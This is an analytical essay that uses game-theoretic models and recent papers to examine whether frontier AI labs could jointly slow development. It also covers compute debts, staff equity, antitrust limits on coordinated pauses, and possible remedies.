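If every lab slowed down together, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips, but no lab would lose customers to a rival that had kept going. Much of what labs and governments fear losing is their position relative to rivals, which wouldn't change if everyone slowed by the same amount. The table shows whether each loss they have named would still occur in a joint slowdown.

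| Loss, with an example | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? | Does it depend on rivals? | Would it remain if everyone slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for a better model (OpenAI's fear after Gemini 3) | Shareholders and staff, while customers gain | Usually, if the company can fund a recovery | Yes | Mostly no |
| A lab cannot pay for the computing power it ordered (Stability AI) | Shareholders first, then suppliers and lenders | Not for most shareholders | Partly, but the bills fall due whatever rivals do | Yes |
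| Staff shares lose their value (Adept) | Staff, especially those no rival wants to hire | Seldom, though leading researchers can earn new shares elsewhere | Partly | Partly, because share prices assume fast growth |
| A country loses its lead (the American fear after DeepSeek's R1) | Its citizens | Usually, unless the new leader can stop others from catching up | Yes | No, if the other country slowed too |
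| A less careful developer gets there first (the reason for founding OpenAI) | Everyone | Not if it ends in catastrophe or dictatorship | Yes | Less of it, because the rival would have more time for safety work |

In most of these cases, fear of falling behind led to spending long before any loss occurred. Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI while its own sales were still growing quickly. Each response also frightened someone else. ChatGPT led Google to declare a code red in 2022, and Google's recovery led OpenAI to declare its own three years later. A joint slowdown would give each company less to react to.

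Compute commitments are different because Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whether or not OpenAI slows down. Most of its computing has gone to research and future models, so it might still be able to pay by using some of that capacity to serve customers. No leading lab has paused development long enough to show whether demand for existing models would keep Anthropic's income growing. If customers are mostly waiting for better models, the chips would sit idle while the payments remained due.

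### A game with two labs

An invented game shows why labs might race even if they would all prefer not to. Two labs compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it takes 90 and leaves the other with 10. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys both businesses, from 5% if neither lab races to 20% if one does and 30% if both do.

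A lab's expected value is its share of the market multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. If both labs race, each has an expected value of 50 × 0.7, or 35. The table shows one lab's expected value in each case.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 47.5 | 8 |
| This lab races | 72 | 35 |

Each lab does better by racing, whether the other lab races or slows. Both therefore race and get 35 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to slow will not solve it, because a lab that trusts its rival's promise gains 24.5 by breaking its own.

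A penalty would make slowing the better choice for each lab. If a regulator fined any racing lab 30, racing would bring in 42 against a slow rival and 5 against a fast one, less than slowing would in either case. Both labs would then slow, so neither would pay the fine, and both would be better off than without it. A chief executive who asks for regulation while racing as hard as possible may therefore be consistent.

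The dilemma also depends on how much of the market the faster lab wins. If a lab racing alone captured 55% instead of 90%, racing alone would be worth 44, less than the 47.5 from slowing together. Slowing would also be better against a rival that raced, because it would be worth 36 and racing would be worth 35. So if Pichai is right that several companies can do well, the labs may have less reason to race than they think.

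### What contracts and catastrophe do to the game

Now suppose that slowing down leaves a lab with 15 in computing bills that it cannot cover. Slowing together is then worth 32.5 to each lab, less than the 35 from racing together, so the labs would no longer want an agreement. Slowing alone is worth minus 7. A government could still impose an agreement, and the public would be much safer, but both labs would have a financial reason to fight it. They would want an agreement again only if their suppliers cut the shortfall below 12.5.

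So far we have assumed that a disaster would destroy only the labs' businesses, but it would also affect their staff. Ignoring the contracts again, suppose each lab counts a disaster as a further loss of 200.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 37.5 | −32 |
| This lab races | 32 | −25 |

Each lab now does best by matching the other's choice to slow down or race, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described for countries. A lab should slow down if it is more than 56% sure that its rival will too, so good inspections could be enough to get both labs to slow down, without any fine.

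The labs reach this position only if they fear disaster enough. A lab that puts the loss from disaster below about 163 races whatever the other does, and one that puts it above 270 slows down whatever the other does. Trust matters only between those two values. Adding the unpaid bills of 15 raises the lower limit from 163 to about 263. With those bills, a lab that puts the loss at 200 would therefore race, breaking an agreement it would otherwise have kept.

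Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found much the same pattern in a more detailed model of two countries. They also found a case that cannot arise between equal labs, in which a country that is well ahead may pause because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the model treats a pause as completely safe. But Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks small.

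*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before a pause can hold. W is the value of winning, D is the size of the loss in a disaster, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence counts as zero. Building it alone is a bad bet if the chance of disaster is greater than W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both estimated the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

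One reader of the post objected that someone running a lab may hope AI will cure ageing in time to save them, which would make winning worth a great deal to them. The zero is also doubtful for a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills, since a pause could ruin it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker result, in which rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This could happen in the two-lab game if one racing lab were as dangerous as two. A lab with a racing rival would then face a 30% chance of disaster whatever it did, so the size of the disaster would not affect its choice between 35 for racing and 7 for slowing. But the size would still matter to a lab whose rival had slowed, because that lab's choice would determine whether anyone raced.

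### *Racing to the Precipice*

Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before ChatGPT. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

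If another team succeeds, the value to a team is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to Δ below the leader's. Overtaking would give it an expected value of s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it has to cut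 its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 1, which means that the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
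| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous in every column, and in these cases so does adding teams. Adding teams doesn't increase the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

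Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. The race is usually most dangerous when all teams know each other's strength as well as their own, though at low enmity this can be safer than letting each team know only its own strength, as the table shows.

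Enmity is the variable most relevant to the argument about less careful rivals. A lab that thinks a competitor's victory would be terrible will take more risks to prevent it, even if it has misjudged the competitor. If Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, as Zarkesh complains, that incentive could also lead it to take more risks.

The model is limited because it assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, that it cannot react if another team cuts corners, and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Many of the newer models change one of these assumptions.

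### More labs, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms race, each spends more of its resources on speed and less on safety. It also finds that firms may keep racing even when they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. This happens in the two-lab game when a disaster lowers payoffs by an extra 200. If both labs race, each expects to lose 25, but a lab that slows while its rival races expects to lose 32.

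In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win. She also warned against assuming that governments should always restrict computing power, because when there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can leave room for safety as well as speed.

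Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared restraint by one lab with a rule for all labs. In Gan's model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

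If only one lab adopted that slower pace, the risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a joint slowdown would bring. Its rivals would slow down a little, cutting the share of their computing power spent on more capable models from 50% to 35%.

Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a racing lab will accept it:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month, and nearly all of this pressure to race comes from the prize. Under a common rule the total is just r, or 0.25%, because a delay that applies to every lab does not change who wins.

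But Gan set κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the model can't be used to test whether the prize has that much influence. The size of the danger is also an assumption. If the risk started at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would still cut it to about 4%.

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord. If the accord's audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would use some of the extra safety to race faster. The same share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4%.

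If every lab published all its capability research at once, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. This gives some support to Jensen Huang's case for openness. But no lab is close to publishing everything, and Chinese labs would get the research too.

### Trust and secrecy

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts this exchange and studies what would happen if each of two firms suspected that the other would never stop.

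When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. Letting the firms see each other's decisions sooner does not always help, because each then has a reason to wait until the other has stopped. But if they can see a stop quickly enough, stopping becomes the better choice again.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed, and a firm that gets ahead of safety research exposes both firms to disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Keeping pace with safety research can be stable if the danger from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing remains stable until the danger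 exceeds (1 − g)α.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The firms could settle into either pattern between those limits. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. Faster safety research narrows the gap and makes slowing down easier to sustain.

A leading lab might dislike parts of the slower outcome. In the scenario described, the leader waits while the trailing firm keeps racing until it catches up. The leader accepts this because the alternative is a more dangerous race, but its shareholders would still see it lose its lead.

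Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide a new model for six months and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firm can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival responds. Evaluators inside the labs, such as those Amodei has proposed, would shorten that delay.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that openness was dangerous, while these economists mostly find that it helps, because they are describing different situations. In the earlier model, a team learns that a rival is close and must choose a safety level it can't change later. When firms can change speed, openness also lets them detect cheating and respond. Publishing training figures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, is therefore safer alongside an agreement than without one.

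### How people play, and what the models leave out

People seem to copy a rival's risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. In an analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the opponent had just made one.

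The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In exploratory analyses, players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it depended on what the player had just done. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but they found no significant difference. A setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

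Most of the models assume a large prize for coming first. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that any country could win one, pointing out that the United States could not impose its will on far weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. China is much stronger than either opponent. If AI brought an advantage too small to be decisive, the United States and China might end up in a more dangerous standoff than before. The examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan are less persuasive if AI can do things that no army could, but they suggest that American officials should explain how they would use a lead before they risk so much to keep it.

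A more serious omission in Gan's model is the labs' bills. A lab's payoff comes at the end of the race and excludes what it earns from customers on the way, so no lab can go bankrupt during the 69-month wait. The common rule would also cut the share of computing power spent on more capable models to 0.06%, almost a complete stop. Labs would have plenty of chips for serving customers but very little new to sell them for nearly six years. A real agreement would probably have to be much less strict, and would therefore reduce the risk less. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

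### Permission to slow down together

A shared limit would do the most to prevent displacement, but competitors who agree to one may break the law. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

In September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown by publicly supporting the essay, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object if a company slows down by itself. If they are right, the law allows a lab to slow down alone, which leaves it with 8 in the two-lab game, but forbids labs from agreeing to slow down together, which gives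 both labs 47.5.

The subscribers still have a point, because that game does not include customers. Companies that stop competing on model quality may find it easier to stop competing on price.

Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, talks between the labs. AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. It could cover safety standards and limits on training, exclude prices and customers, and require a government official to attend the meetings. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

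Clearer rules would help even if nobody agreed to slow down. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems because the law is too uncertain. Congress could also set the limit itself, so the labs would only have to obey it.

### Reducing the other losses

Even with the government's permission, labs would still have to pay for computing power. Suppose a lab owes $60 billion a year for five years, but a slowdown leaves it only $40 billion a year to pay with. It could pay if its suppliers spread the same $300 billion over seven and a half years. The suppliers would want interest, and their chips would age in the meantime, but they might still agree because several of them own shares in the labs.

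Labs should ask suppliers to renegotiate their contracts before a slowdown begins. Once every lab has cut back, a supplier will struggle to find another tenant and will be unwilling to give up the contracts it has. New contracts could let a lab postpone payments if a legal limit on training takes effect. Suppliers would charge more for that, but a lab that says it wants such a limit ought to be willing to pay.

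Staff need a way to sell some of their shares before anything goes wrong. Private labs could hold regular sales, as OpenAI did in October 2025, or pay more in cash. Neither would protect the value of the shares that staff keep, but fewer employees would have all their savings depend on how fast their employer moves.

Governments can protect a national lead without racing, by guarding models against theft and making them harder to copy. Chip controls could also help, but China may refuse an agreement that leaves them in place. The United States might have to relax some controls in return for inspections, giving up part of its lead to better protect the rest.

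The danger from a less careful rival falls if all the labs have to meet the same safety standards and let outsiders check that they do. Armstrong and his co-authors also recommended building trust between teams and encouraging mergers, since fewer teams usually meant less danger. A merger would be much harder to undo than a shared limit. It would also give more power to whoever ran the combined lab, and OpenAI's founders feared in 2015 that Google would gain that kind of power.
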